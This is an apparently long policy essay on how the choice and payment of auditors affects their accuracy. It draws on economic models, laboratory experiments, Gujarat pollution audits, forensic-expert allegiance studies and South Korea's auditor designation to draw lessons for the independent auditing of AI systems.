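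Ratings contain more errors when the firm orders them than when investors do, and in both cases they contain more than would be best for society. Hidden effort helps to explain why accuracy falls short of the social optimum. A customer who cannot see the agency's effort has to reward results, for example with a bonus if the rating turns out to be right. If the agency cannot lose much when it is wrong, the bonus has to exceed what the extra effort costs. The customer treats the excess as an expense and so settles for less accuracy than a social planner would, because the planner would count the excess only as a transfer from the customer to the agency.

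Investors are the nearest equivalent in this model to people affected by an AI system, since they bear the consequences of a bad rating. The model therefore suggests that audits would be more accurate if the affected people ordered them. However, investors in the model order ratings too often. Whoever orders the rating, the agency may also be slow to admit its mistakes, because the customer has to reward both the original rating and any later correction, and these incentives conflict.

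The comparison with AI is weakest where it assumes that the people affected can act as investors do. An investor who dislikes a rating can decline to invest, but a job applicant usually cannot refuse screening by an employer's software. Investors often have large sums at stake, whereas each applicant has little reason to pay for an audit that would benefit thousands of others. Employees with a union or works council can share the cost, but most chatbot users have no such body.

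Paying auditors for results is also harder with AI than with credit ratings. A default shows that a favourable rating may have been wrong. But if an auditor says that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, a year without one reveals almost nothing about how carefully the auditor worked. Paying for results is easier with audits of hiring software, because a second auditor could examine the same decisions later. In both cases, effort improves accuracy only if the auditor has access to the evidence.

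### Why two partisans can find more than one neutral investigator

If affected people and developers each choose an auditor, a decision-maker may get two partisan reports. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues that this can be better than one neutral report, even if the neutral investigator is perfectly honest. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) gives a simple early version of the model.

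In a hypothetical case, a regulator can loosen, tighten or keep the limits on a company's shift-scheduling software. There may be evidence for loosening and separate evidence for tightening. Searching for each kind costs an investigator $10,000 and succeeds 60% of the time. If only one kind turns up, the regulator follows it. If both or neither turn up, the limits stay as they are.

The regulator can base the investigator's pay on its own decision but not on the evidence, because nobody can describe useful evidence in a contract before finding it. So an investigator who finds two conflicting pieces of evidence earns the same as one who did nothing.

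Suppose the regulator hires one neutral investigator and pays a bonus whenever the limits change. An investigator who looks for one kind of evidence earns the bonus 60% of the time. Looking for both kinds costs another $10,000, and the limits then change only if exactly one search succeeds, which happens 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, of the time. The second search lowers the chance of a bonus, so no bonus is large enough to make it worthwhile. Tirole shows that this is true whenever a search succeeds more than half the time. If each search succeeds 30% of the time, a large enough bonus will get the investigator to do both, but the regulator pays $35,000 on average for searches that cost $20,000.

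Now suppose the regulator hires two advocates and pays each only if the decision goes that advocate's way. Each advocate wins when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 24% of the time. A prize of $41,667 therefore just covers, on average, the $10,000 cost of a search. In general the prize is K/[x(1 − x)], where K is the cost of a search and x is its chance of success. Both advocates search, and the regulator spends $20,000 on average.

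The argument assumes that investigators' pay depends on the decision reached. If the regulator could pay for each piece of evidence instead, one investigator would do just as well. AI auditing sometimes allows this, since a company can pay a fixed reward for each security flaw that its engineers can reproduce. It is much harder to put a price on a judgement that a developer's safety case is unsound. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that reward information and finds that partisans are still cheaper to hire than impartial experts. An expert who already wants to protect workers, for instance, may need a smaller bonus to look for harm.

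Hiding evidence is a more serious problem. The 1999 model assumes that advocates can neither forge nor conceal evidence (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003, *Sequential Advocacy*). If they can conceal it, Tirole argues, an advocate who finds evidence for the other side will hide it, and the status quo may then survive only because one side hid something and the other found nothing. He calls this "excessive balancing". A neutral investigator on a bonus may also hide evidence, since two findings that cancel out earn nothing. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, drop the assumption that the decision-maker can promise payments in advance. They find that each expert may then investigate less because the other is there, so a decision-maker can be better off with one biased expert than with two opposed ones.

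Beniers and colleagues also find that having the advocates work in turn can be cheaper. If both search over a long period and one finds something early, the other needs a reward for pulling the decision back to the status quo. But an advocate might then collect that reward without doing any work. When they work in turn, the decision-maker can set the second advocate's reward based on what the first found. The drawback is a slower decision or less searching. AI companies already publish risk reports that outsiders then review, so an expert chosen by affected people could take the second turn.

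Letting opposing sides each pick an auditor also works well in the worked example. If the developer picks the most lenient of the five auditors, the employees pick the strictest and the regulator averages their reports, the hazardous system passes only 2.5% of the time, compared with 7.9% for the average of two randomly chosen auditors. The extremes cancel out because biases in the example are symmetrical. Robertson warns that hearing one expert from each side gives too much weight to whichever side has less support in the field. If 95 experts out of 100 thought a system safe, a regulator who heard one from each side might think the question was unsettled.

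### When the developer holds all the data

In the advocates model, both sides are equally able to find information. With AI, the developer usually has the training records, the internal tests and the staff who understand them, while an expert chosen by employees or users may have only the finished product.

Suppose the company's investigator still succeeds 60% of the time, but the employees' expert, who lacks the data, succeeds only 10% of the time. The limits are then loosened in 54% of cases and tightened in 4%, compared with 24% each when both have equal access. The employees' expert wins so rarely that the prize needed to cover the cost of a search rises from $41,667 to $250,000. If the expert can see nothing, no prize is large enough, and the regulator hears only the company's case but believes it has heard both sides.

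Giving affected people the right to choose an auditor could therefore achieve very little without a right to the data. A decision-maker can partly make up for missing access by treating silence as a bad sign. Beniers and colleagues describe earlier work by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in which a sophisticated decision-maker draws conclusions from what an interested party fails to reveal. A regulator could do the same when a developer refuses to share test results. This works only if the regulator knows what the developer has and has no reason to accept the refusal. AI companies can often plausibly cite trade secrets or security.

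### Regulators as selectors

A regulator doesn't profit from a lenient report the way a developer does, but it may not gain much from an accurate one either. Tirole gives several reasons why governments rarely offer officials strong rewards for good performance. Agencies have several goals, many of which nobody can measure, and often there is no similar agency to compare them with. An AI regulator might have to protect the public, encourage innovation and keep costs down. It would be easy to measure how many audits it arranged and how quickly, but much harder to measure how many faults its auditors missed.

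Heavier fines for developers may not make up for careless auditing. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses a result from inspection games, which are models of an inspector and someone who may break the rules. If fines go up, rule-breaking becomes less attractive, so the inspector checks less often, until breaking the rules is worth the risk again. In equilibrium, the amount of rule-breaking depends on the inspector's costs and rewards. The result suggests a regulator should worry at least as much about what its auditors gain from finding a fault as about the size of developers' fines.

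Regulators can also come to serve the industry they oversee, which economists call *capture*. In Tirole's account, capture is possible because officials know more than the politicians they answer to and can slant what they report, perhaps with a later job in the industry in mind. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) also allows for capture by groups outside the industry, so a regulator might favour a well-organised union over the company. In *Activists versus Captured Regulators* (Daubanes and Rochet, 2013), activists who don't respond to money confront a captured regulator. That is an argument for giving affected people some part in choosing auditors, although people who aren't swayed by money may still pick an auditor who exaggerates.

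In the worked example, if one regulator in five is captured and picks the most lenient of the five candidates while the rest choose at random, the hazardous system passes 24% of the time. A compulsory lottery would bring the figure back to 15.9%, even with captured officials in charge, because they would no longer choose the auditor. Robertson proposes a similar system for court experts, in which an intermediary would choose at random from a list of competent people and would not tell the expert which side had asked for the opinion. An AI auditor will usually know whose system is being tested, but need not know whether the developer, a regulator or a union requested the audit.

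A lottery cannot correct a bias that all the eligible auditors share. If the average auditor leans half a unit towards developers, a random draw clears the hazardous system 30.9% of the time. Brundage and colleagues would bar auditors with a direct financial stake, and they note that many experts on the most advanced AI hold shares in the companies that build it. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a similar problem with AI auditors, which tend to miss the same faults as the systems they check if both run on the same underlying model. Whoever decides which auditors are eligible may therefore have more influence than the person running the lottery, and a developer that lost the right to choose its auditor would have good reason to lobby over eligibility.

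## Experiments that change who chooses the auditor

Researchers have tested how far auditors favour their clients in experiments that randomly assign who hires the auditor or which side an expert works for. The experiments concerned company accounts, factories and sex offenders, and none involved AI. In some of them, volunteers played the auditors.

### Investors as selectors

Managers have long influenced who audits their company's accounts, although investors are the ones who rely on the audit. In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) used laboratory markets to test what happens when investors hire and fire the auditor instead. They counted independence violations, in which an auditor gives up an honest judgement to suit a client. Such violations are hard to observe in real audits, but laboratory researchers control what the auditor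 sees and can compare it with the auditor's report.

Violations were significantly less common when investors could hire and fire auditors. The drop in violations also seems to have increased the combined gains of everyone in the market, so investors' gains did not come only from managers' losses.

This experiment comes closest to letting the people who rely on an audit choose the auditor. But investors have a particular reason to want accuracy, because they pay too much if they believe an overly favourable report and miss a good investment if they believe an overly harsh one. Employees who face new shift-scheduling software suffer if an auditor misses a fault, but a false alarm mostly hurts their employer. Letting employees choose should make auditors less eager to please the employer, but it may not make auditors accurate if employees prefer a critical report.

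Mayhew and Pike also transferred both hiring and firing from managers to investors at the same time, so their experiment doesn't show why violations fell. Investors may have picked more honest auditors, or the auditors may have stopped worrying about what managers would do to them.

In *Realigning Auditors' Accountability*, Hurley, Mayhew and Obermire (2019) ran laboratory markets in which either a manager hired the auditor or an independent third party assigned one at random. They also told some auditors explicitly that they were working on the investors' behalf. Audits improved significantly when auditors no longer depended on the manager for their next job (economic accountability) and were instead told that the investors were their client (psychological accountability), even though the third party ignored how well auditors had performed.

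In a further treatment, the third party was more likely to hire auditors with a better record of accuracy, and Hurley and colleagues found that quality rose again. A lottery removes an auditor's reason to please the client but doesn't supply a reason to do the job well. A lottery for AI auditors might therefore work better if accurate auditors were more likely to be chosen, provided somebody could measure their accuracy. Telling auditors whom they work for would cost almost nothing, but it might achieve little alone, because the main result comes from changing both the message and the hiring rule.

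Volunteers in a laboratory may behave differently from professionals with careers to protect. In *Does regulator designation of auditors improve independence?*, Tang, Ruan and Yang (2017) surveyed 81 auditors in eastern China about a disputed correction to a company's accounts. The correction was large enough to affect whether the company could meet the terms of its loans. Some auditors read that a government bureau had assigned them to the company, and others that the company had hired them. Those assigned by the bureau felt less pressure and were more willing to challenge the company. The difference was larger when the auditor faced little risk of a lawsuit, which suggests that who appoints the auditor matters most where courts do little to discipline auditors.

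These auditors said what they would do in a hypothetical case, which is a weaker test than South Korea's assignment of auditors to real companies. The bureaus also look after the state's holdings in the companies concerned, so they resemble Mayhew and Pike's investors at least as much as they resemble a neutral regulator.

A working paper, *Auditor Hiring Control* (2023), reports evidence that points the other way. In separate experiments, highly experienced auditors and people who prepare company accounts both saw management as more powerful when it controlled the hiring of the auditor. But the auditors who saw management as more powerful were *more* willing to challenge it, which surprised the paper's author. Perhaps experienced auditors become warier of a client with that much power. The link is between a perception and a decision, so it is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of auditors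 hired in different ways, but it is a reason not to assume that every professional favours whoever hired them.

### Choosing the auditor and paying the auditor

In all of these studies, the audited company loses its say in who audits it. Whether the company must also stop paying the auditor matters a great deal for AI, because audits of advanced models are expensive and the developers have the money. If a fee from the audited company were enough to corrupt an auditor, taxpayers, charities or the affected people would have to pay instead.

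In *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, Pensamiento and Valdés tested the effect of changing who chooses the auditor. The detailed results are in an online appendix. A social audit checks whether a supplier treats its workers and surroundings responsibly, usually for a company that buys from it. In the first study 100 people played auditors, and in the second 90 did, with an average age of about 20. Others played the suppliers.

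Each supplier had either good or poor practices. The auditor saw imperfect evidence of these, a set of plates with some damaged, and then had to report the supplier as good or poor. A supplier earned more from a favourable report. A nonprofit organisation gained if the report was right and lost if it was wrong. An auditor who got it wrong had a 5% chance of losing 25 tokens, the game's currency. After each of the six rounds, the researchers mixed everyone into new groups of two suppliers and two auditors.

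The auditor's fee was 60 tokens in every version. In one version, the first supplier in each group looked at both auditors' past reports, chose one and paid the fee, and the second supplier paid the remaining auditor. In another, suppliers paid the fee but were matched with auditors at random. In the last, matching was also random, but suppliers did not pay the fee. An auditor matched with the first supplier saved 50 tokens in costs in the first study and 25 in the second. An auditor's reports could affect its chance of getting that saving only when suppliers chose the auditor.

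| The supplier's role | Favourable reports, first study | Favourable reports, second study | Second study, when the evidence suggested poor practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose and paid the auditor | 74% | 69% | 42% |
| Only paid | 60% | 64% | 20% |
| Neither | 64% | 62% | 21% |

The evidence was equally favourable on average in all three versions. In the first study, after accounting for what each auditor had seen, the odds of a favourable report were 58% lower when the supplier only paid the auditor, and 49% lower when it did neither, than when it both chose and paid. In the second study, the overall gaps were small enough to be due to chance, but a clear difference remained among suppliers with less than a one-in-three chance of having good practices, where it mattered most. Payment alone made no detectable difference in either study.

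Auditors chosen by suppliers thought no better of their clients than auditors with no tie to the supplier did. In the first study, both groups put the chance of good practices at 63% on average. Their reports differed because the auditors chosen by suppliers sometimes reported a supplier as good when they thought it was probably bad.

Auditors had a motive to report favourably. Those who had done so more than 80% of the time ended up with the first supplier in 65% of rounds, compared with 34% to 42% for stricter auditors. The researchers calculated that a purely selfish auditor would have cleared every supplier. The real auditors cleared far fewer, so they were often honest despite these incentives.

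Gratitude seems to have played a part too. In the second study, when the evidence was weak or mixed, chosen auditors who said they felt a strong obligation to the supplier gave favourable reports 69% of the time, compared with 42% for those who felt little obligation. When suppliers paid the auditors but didn't choose them, the figures were 39% and 38%. This is suggestive at best, because the groups were small and the auditors described their feelings after the game, when some may have been rationalising their reports.

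Both auditors in a group worked in every round, so a supplier could leave a strict auditor to the other supplier but could not drive that auditor out of business. The extra leniency therefore came entirely from auditors changing what they reported. In a real market, strict auditors would also lose work, so the total effect could be larger.

The practical lesson is that a company can keep paying for its audits if somebody else chooses the auditor. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can already appoint a skilled person at a firm's expense, and the compulsory fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would extend the idea to AI developers. An employer could likewise pay for an expert chosen by its employees. The EU's Digital Services Act has the platform both choose and pay its auditor, the arrangement that produced the most lenient reports in the game.

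Pensamiento and Valdés did not test what happens when the supplier chooses the auditor but someone else pays. METR is in this position with Anthropic, which chose it but gives it no cash. METR can refuse the money on its own, and doing so may help, but in this experiment payment alone did no harm. If auditors feel obliged to a client for picking them, an unpaid auditor could feel obliged too.

The game also left out some of the ways payment can weaken audits in business. The supplier paid a fixed fee that it could not negotiate, delay or withhold. The auditors got their evidence free, so they could not save money by looking less carefully. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories did bargain over the price of their audits, and audit quality suffered.

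### Polluting factories in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The state regulator certifies the auditors and renews their certificates every two years. A firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it can lose its certificate for filing false reports. Each plant chooses its auditor from the certified firms and pays for the audit. This is a designation system, similar to those American states have been considering for AI.

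In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report that the regulators, auditors and plants they asked all agreed that the audit system's information was unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the price plants paid, many auditors could not have taken all the samples they reported. According to the researchers' evaluation report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit businesses because accurate reports did not pay.

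The researchers worked with the regulator to try something different at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, a randomly chosen 233 of them came under a reformed system with four features:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
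- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

The remaining 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent engineers to re-measure pollution at some of these plants too, without warning the auditors, to compare how honest auditors were under the two systems.

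Auditors chosen by the plants reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust from a boiler. They put 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. An invented reading slightly below the limit costs nothing and keeps the client out of trouble without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, to about 5%.

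Plants in the reformed system responded by polluting less. Roughly six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the drop was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extreme readings at plants outside the reform, and capping those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

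The cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the regulator's penalties, which gave only the dirtiest plants a strong reason to pollute less. A plant slightly over the limit seldom faced a severe penalty, but one at more than ten times the limit had over a 70% chance of a closure warning or of losing its electricity.

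The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who chose the auditor, because all the plants in the reformed system got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, and later the bonus as well. The researchers had too few plants to test each part alone, and they argue that each part depends on the others to work. If plants still chose, a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors work, even with some back-checking. An assigned auditor could take a bribe if nobody checked the readings, and could not afford to take readings if the fee were too low.

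Some of the data give some indication of what each part of the reform did. Readings in the reformed system were higher from the start, before there was any bonus. They rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, which suggests that paying for accuracy also helped, unless something else changed at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors who had recently been back-checked became more accurate at plants that still chose them. If so, checking can improve reports even when the audited party chooses the auditor.

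The reform worked by changing how the same auditors reported, not by replacing bad auditors with good ones. Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when the researchers had assigned them than when the plant had hired them. Comparing the same firms' readings directly with back-checks gives a result in the same direction, but it is less certain, since a difference at least that large would arise by chance 12% of the time. So the trouble in Gujarat was mostly auditors pleasing their clients or skimping on the work, and plants did not need to find an unusually lenient firm. This is encouraging for AI, where skilled evaluators are scarce, because the same evaluators might report more accurately under different terms.

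Adding inspections achieved less than changing the audits. In a separate part of the experiment, the regulator's inspectors increased their visits to some plants from about two a year to about four. They cited more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution.

The results at the plants outside the reform are a warning about relying on designation. Auditors there had to be certified, faced a limit on repeat business and could lose their certificates, yet they falsely reported almost three in ten readings as legal. The regulator barely reviewed the audits it received, though, and a more active one might have got better results from the same rules.

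The back-checks would be the hardest part of the reform to copy. An engineer who samples the same pipe a week after another can expect a similar reading, but evaluators with the same access to Anthropic's confidential material could still disagree about how risky its models are.

### Experts who drift towards the side that hired them

The auditors in the social-audit game knew they were being generous, but an expert can also favour a client without realising it. This bias, called adversarial allegiance, is hard to detect in real court cases because lawyers look for experts who already agree with them. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) describes field studies in which both sides' experts scored each sex offender and tended to give scores that helped their own side. Those studies could not show whether the lawyers chose sympathetic experts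 or the experts changed their views after taking the job.

Murrie, Boccaccini and other psychologists used deception to separate the two in an experiment reported in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two common methods of assessing offenders if they would return a few weeks later to score case files for $100 each. When 108 of them came back, a retired lawyer met them and spoke for 15 minutes about the case. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. Everyone then scored the same files from real past cases, and four people guessed the truth about the experiment.

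The experts were assigned to sides at random, not picked for their opinions, so those sympathetic to the prosecution were as likely to end up on one side as the other. Any consistent gap between the two groups therefore had to come from what happened after they joined a side.

On the 40-point Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the offenders about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The researchers then compared every possible pairing of a prosecution expert with a defence expert, as a court might hear them. In 29% of the pairings, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Ordinary disagreement should produce a gap that large in that direction less than 3% of the time.

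Psychologists often express such gaps as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. The largest gap in this experiment was 0.85. If the scores follow a bell curve, this means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give the offender a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if allegiance had no effect.

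The spread within a group measures how much experts differ when they examine the same file for the same side, as does the unit in the worked example. If both sides contributed equally to the largest gap, each pulled its experts by about 0.43 of a unit, slightly less than the half unit assumed in the example for auditors who want to please. The equal split is a guess because the experiment had no neutral group, and it may be that only one side's experts moved.

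Allegiance affected scores less on the second method, the Static-99R, which relies more on facts in the offender's record, while the checklist asks for judgements such as whether someone is superficially charming. According to the blog post *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), the gap between the two sides' Static-99R scores was statistically significant for only one of the four offenders.

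Leaving less room for judgement in the scoring may move the bias to the way results are reported. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a later survey of 109 evaluators on how they present Static-99R results. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour ways of reporting a score that make the risk look as low as possible. This was not an experiment, so the difference may come from which evaluators work for the defence rather than from the work itself. But an AI auditor also has to choose which benchmark or comparison group to put beside a result, and fixed rules for the test itself would leave that choice open.

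The closest thing to a repeat of the experiment produced a more mixed result. McAuliff and Arter (2016) asked 100 experts on children's testimony to review a police interview with a five-year-old in an invented abuse case. The study randomly varied whether the request came from the prosecution or the defence, and whether the interviewer had asked leading questions. Experts planned to emphasise points that favoured their own side when the interview was good, but not when it was plainly bad. The side they were on did not significantly affect how they rated the quality of the interview or the accuracy of the child. Palo Alto University's summary of the findings, *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, has a title that nearly reverses them.

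Allegiance influenced the experts, but not in every case. Its effect was strongest where the evidence was open to argument, and it changed which points they stressed more than it changed their verdicts. McAuliff and Arter suspect that most real evidence is neither very good nor very bad. If so, allegiance effects would be common in practice.

Their experts were also more willing to testify for the prosecution when the interview was good, and for the defence when it was bad. Likewise, an auditor who thinks a system is safe may turn down an invitation from people complaining about it, while one who distrusts the developer may accept. Whoever chooses the auditor can therefore end up with a sympathetic one without trying to.

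### When affected people choose the expert

No experiment has assigned AI auditors to work for employees, residents or users. Studies of court experts are the best available guide, and they give little reason to think that such auditors would be immune to bias toward the side that hired them. In the 2013 experiment, believing they worked for one side was enough to bias experts, after a 15-minute talk with a lawyer and the promise of a few hundred dollars. A union or a tenants' group can brief and pay an auditor as easily as a developer can. An auditor who has spent weeks listening to workers describe unfair shifts, or an evaluator with a desk at an AI company, may feel more loyalty than those experts did. The experiments were too short to test either case.

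McAuliff and Arter also noticed that experts on both sides dwelt more on the interview's weaknesses than on its strengths, perhaps because a single flaw is easier to point to than general soundness. If this habit carries over to AI audits, it would add to the effect of allegiance in an auditor chosen by affected people, since both would lead to reporting more faults, but would counteract allegiance in a developer's auditor. The affected people's auditor would therefore tend to miss fewer faults and raise more false alarms.

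Declarations of independence are unlikely to help much. Auditors can declare shares, fees and friendships, but they may not know they are biased, just as the court experts did not. Pacific Standard reports that when Murrie and Boccaccini sent the participants their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to allegiance, people tended to name someone unlike themselves. Those in public service blamed private practitioners, and older experts blamed younger ones. Auditors who work for communities may be especially sure of their own good faith because they are not working for a powerful client.

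The weaker results on the Static-99R suggest that a more practical safeguard is to limit how much the auditor has to judge after taking the job. The auditor could publish the tests, pass marks and comparison groups before seeing the system, and report every result in the same form. Another auditor could then repeat the measurements, as the engineers did in Gujarat. This would suit a check for bias in hiring software better than a broad inquiry into whether a system treats workers decently, where much of the value comes from the expert's judgement. A union that wants a regulator to believe its expert has good reason to accept these rules, even though they limit how much the expert can help its case.

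## Auditors assigned by regulators and ratings paid for by investors

South Korea has tried several ways of choosing companies' financial auditors. The accountants' professional body assigned them until 1984, according to *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (Bae, Kallapur and Rho, 2013). Critics said that auditors who got work automatically had no reason to improve. Companies then chose their own auditors, and critics blamed poor audits on unrestrained competition for clients. Since 1991 the financial regulator has assigned auditors to some companies and let the rest choose. Korean law calls these assignments *designation*, but they go further than the American schemes of that name because the regulator decides who carries out a particular audit.

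### Assigning auditors to problem companies

The Financial Supervisory Service (FSS) assigns auditors to companies whose managers have strong reasons to pressure their auditors. Its criteria have included heavy debt, an owner who also runs the company, a bad result in an earlier review of the accounts, and an improper change of auditor. The FSS ranks audit firms by a score based mainly on size, ranks the companies by assets, and matches the two lists in order, starting from the top. A company can hardly predict which firm it will get. Each year the FSS decides whether to continue the assignment, and after three years it assigns a different auditor. Once the FSS releases a company, the company can choose its own auditor again and may keep the assigned one.

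*Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?* (Kim and Yi, 2009) found significantly lower discretionary accruals at companies with assigned auditors than at companies that chose their own. Discretionary accruals are the part of reported profit that seems to depend on managers' judgement, so a lower figure suggests that managers inflated profits less. The difference remained when the comparison included only companies that had changed auditors, so having a new auditor did not fully explain it.

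Bae, Kallapur and Rho examined 8,618 annual audits of listed companies between 1993 and 2008, including 1,024 by assigned auditors, and found no consistent gain from having regulators assign the auditor. Assigned auditors worked fewer hours and were no more likely to give a critical opinion. Their clients' discretionary accruals were larger in absolute value. Assigned auditors charged about 29% more, after the study adjusted for size, debt and other differences between companies.

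Bae and colleagues reproduced Kim and Yi's result with the same method and traced the disagreement to several choices, mainly the comparison group. Kim and Yi had compared companies with assigned auditors only with companies that never had one during the period. When the comparison also included years when the same companies had no assigned auditor, the apparent advantage disappeared. An updated paper of the same name by Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021) compares each company only with itself and again finds no gain.

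Comparing a company with itself over time controls for traits that don't change, but the FSS tends to assign an auditor when a company is in trouble and release the company when the trouble has eased. Bae, Kallapur and Rho found that discretionary accruals fell and audit hours rose in the first year after release, but a recovering company might show the same changes. The size of their estimate is also hard to believe. Discretionary accruals averaged 9.8% of assets under assigned auditors and 8.7% otherwise, a gap of about one percentage point, yet the gap is 16 points after statistical adjustments. The paper is better evidence that assignment failed to help than that it did harm.

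Assigned auditors may have failed to do better because they still had a reason to please the companies they audited. In an ordinary year, companies replaced 15% of the auditors they had chosen. When the FSS released companies from assignment, they replaced 47% of their assigned auditors. The other 53% kept the client, so an assigned auditor on good terms with the managers could reasonably hope to stay on. More than half of all assignments ended after one year, so that opportunity often came soon.

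The same figures also support the opposite argument, because an auditor who expects to lose the client anyway gains less by pleasing it, and nobody knows how many clients a strict auditor would have kept. Bae and colleagues therefore looked separately at 64 assignments that ran for more than three years, after which the rules required the auditor to leave. The results were similar, although the auditors could not have known at the start how long the assignment would last. A regulator that assigned auditors to AI developers could remove the motive to please a developer by barring it from hiring the same firm for several years afterwards.

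Other research on the selective system is more favourable. In a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, Chung found that after the law passed, discretionary accruals fell at companies likely to be assigned an auditor. *The Effect Of Changes In The Audit Systems On Earnings Management* reports less manipulation of profits at 83 companies that went public with assigned auditors than in comparison groups. *The effects of auditor designation by the regulator on auditor decisions* (2020) gave Korean auditors a hypothetical case about a company that might have to record a loss on an asset. Assignment seemed to make them less tolerant of aggressive accounting and more likely to agree with one another. But the client was invented, so the auditors had nothing to lose by being strict.

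### What discretionary accruals measure

A company's profit is rarely the same as the cash it took in. If a company delivers $10 million of goods in December and the customer pays in February, the sale counts towards December's profit. Accountants call such differences *accruals*. Some accruals depend on estimates, such as how many customers will never pay, and managers can skew those estimates to make profits look better.

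Researchers cannot see the shading, so they use sales growth and figures from the same industry to predict a company's accruals, and call the remainder discretionary. If a company with assets of $1,000 million has accruals of $50 million and the model predicts $30 million, the discretionary part is $20 million, or 2% of assets. That $20 million might come from overly optimistic estimates of what customers will pay, or from one large order in December.

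A good audit can make the figure worse. Suppose $60 million of the company's inventory is unsaleable, and a new auditor insists on writing it off. Accruals fall from $50 million to −$10 million, which is $40 million below the prediction. The accounts are more accurate, but a researcher who counts deviations in either direction records discretionary accruals of 4% of assets, twice as much as before, while one who treats only upward deviations as suspicious records an improvement. The companies that the FSS selects are probably the most likely to need such write-offs, so part of the dispute over the selective system may come from how researchers measure audit quality.

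The other common measures are also indirect. Long hours may mean thorough or slow work, and a critical opinion may reflect a strict auditor or a failing company. Researchers who study company accounts usually have nothing like Gujarat's back-checks to compare with the auditor's report, so a null result may mean only that they could not detect an improvement.

### Six years of choice, then three of assignment

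Korea extended auditor assignment to ordinary companies after a scandal at Daewoo Shipbuilding, where the audit firm Anjin overlooked an accounting fraud of 5.7 trillion won, according to Ji, in *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*. The Financial Services Commission, or FSC (2024), says that under a law in force since November 2018, a company chooses its auditor for six years and the authorities then appoint one for three. The rule covers listed companies and large unlisted ones run by their owners. The first of these audits covered the 2020 accounts. Korea also kept its selective system alongside this periodic one, and the share of listed companies with an assigned auditor rose from 8.4% in 2017 to more than half in 2021.

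The periodic system should provide a fairer test, since a company's turn comes whether or not it is in trouble, but the results still conflict. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, link assignment to better reporting, judged mainly by how far companies smooth their profits from year to year. *Audit Quality under Periodic Auditor Designation, Voluntary Auditor Appointments* (2025) also reports an improvement, greatest where auditors put in the most effort. But *Three-Year Audit Quality under Periodic Designation* (2025) reports that quality fell on average and rose only where the previous auditor had served for six years or more.

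In *Impact of Periodic Auditor Designation on Audit Quality*, Mun found no significant effect after allowing for other differences between companies. The authorities don't publish which companies they assign auditors to under the periodic system, so Mun treated companies as assigned if they changed auditors in 2019 or 2020 after six years with the same firm. The 2019 changes probably came too early to be periodic assignments, which would make any difference between the two groups harder to detect.

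Researchers have also counted restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Song and Choe, in *A Study of the Effects of Periodic Auditor Designation System*, found fewer restatements under periodic assignment but more corrections of financial items, and interpreted both as good signs. Yoon and Chung (2025), in *Regulatory reinforcement, audit effort, and market perceptions of restatements*, compared 12,970 sets of annual accounts from before and after the 2018 law and found that restatements became more common. They attribute 44% of the rise to longer audit hours, reasoning that auditors who look harder find more old mistakes. Investors seem to have agreed, because restatements no longer weakened the link between a company's reported profits and its share price. A restatement can therefore count against the auditor who missed an error or in favour of the one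 who found it, and so can a fault discovered in an AI system after an audit.

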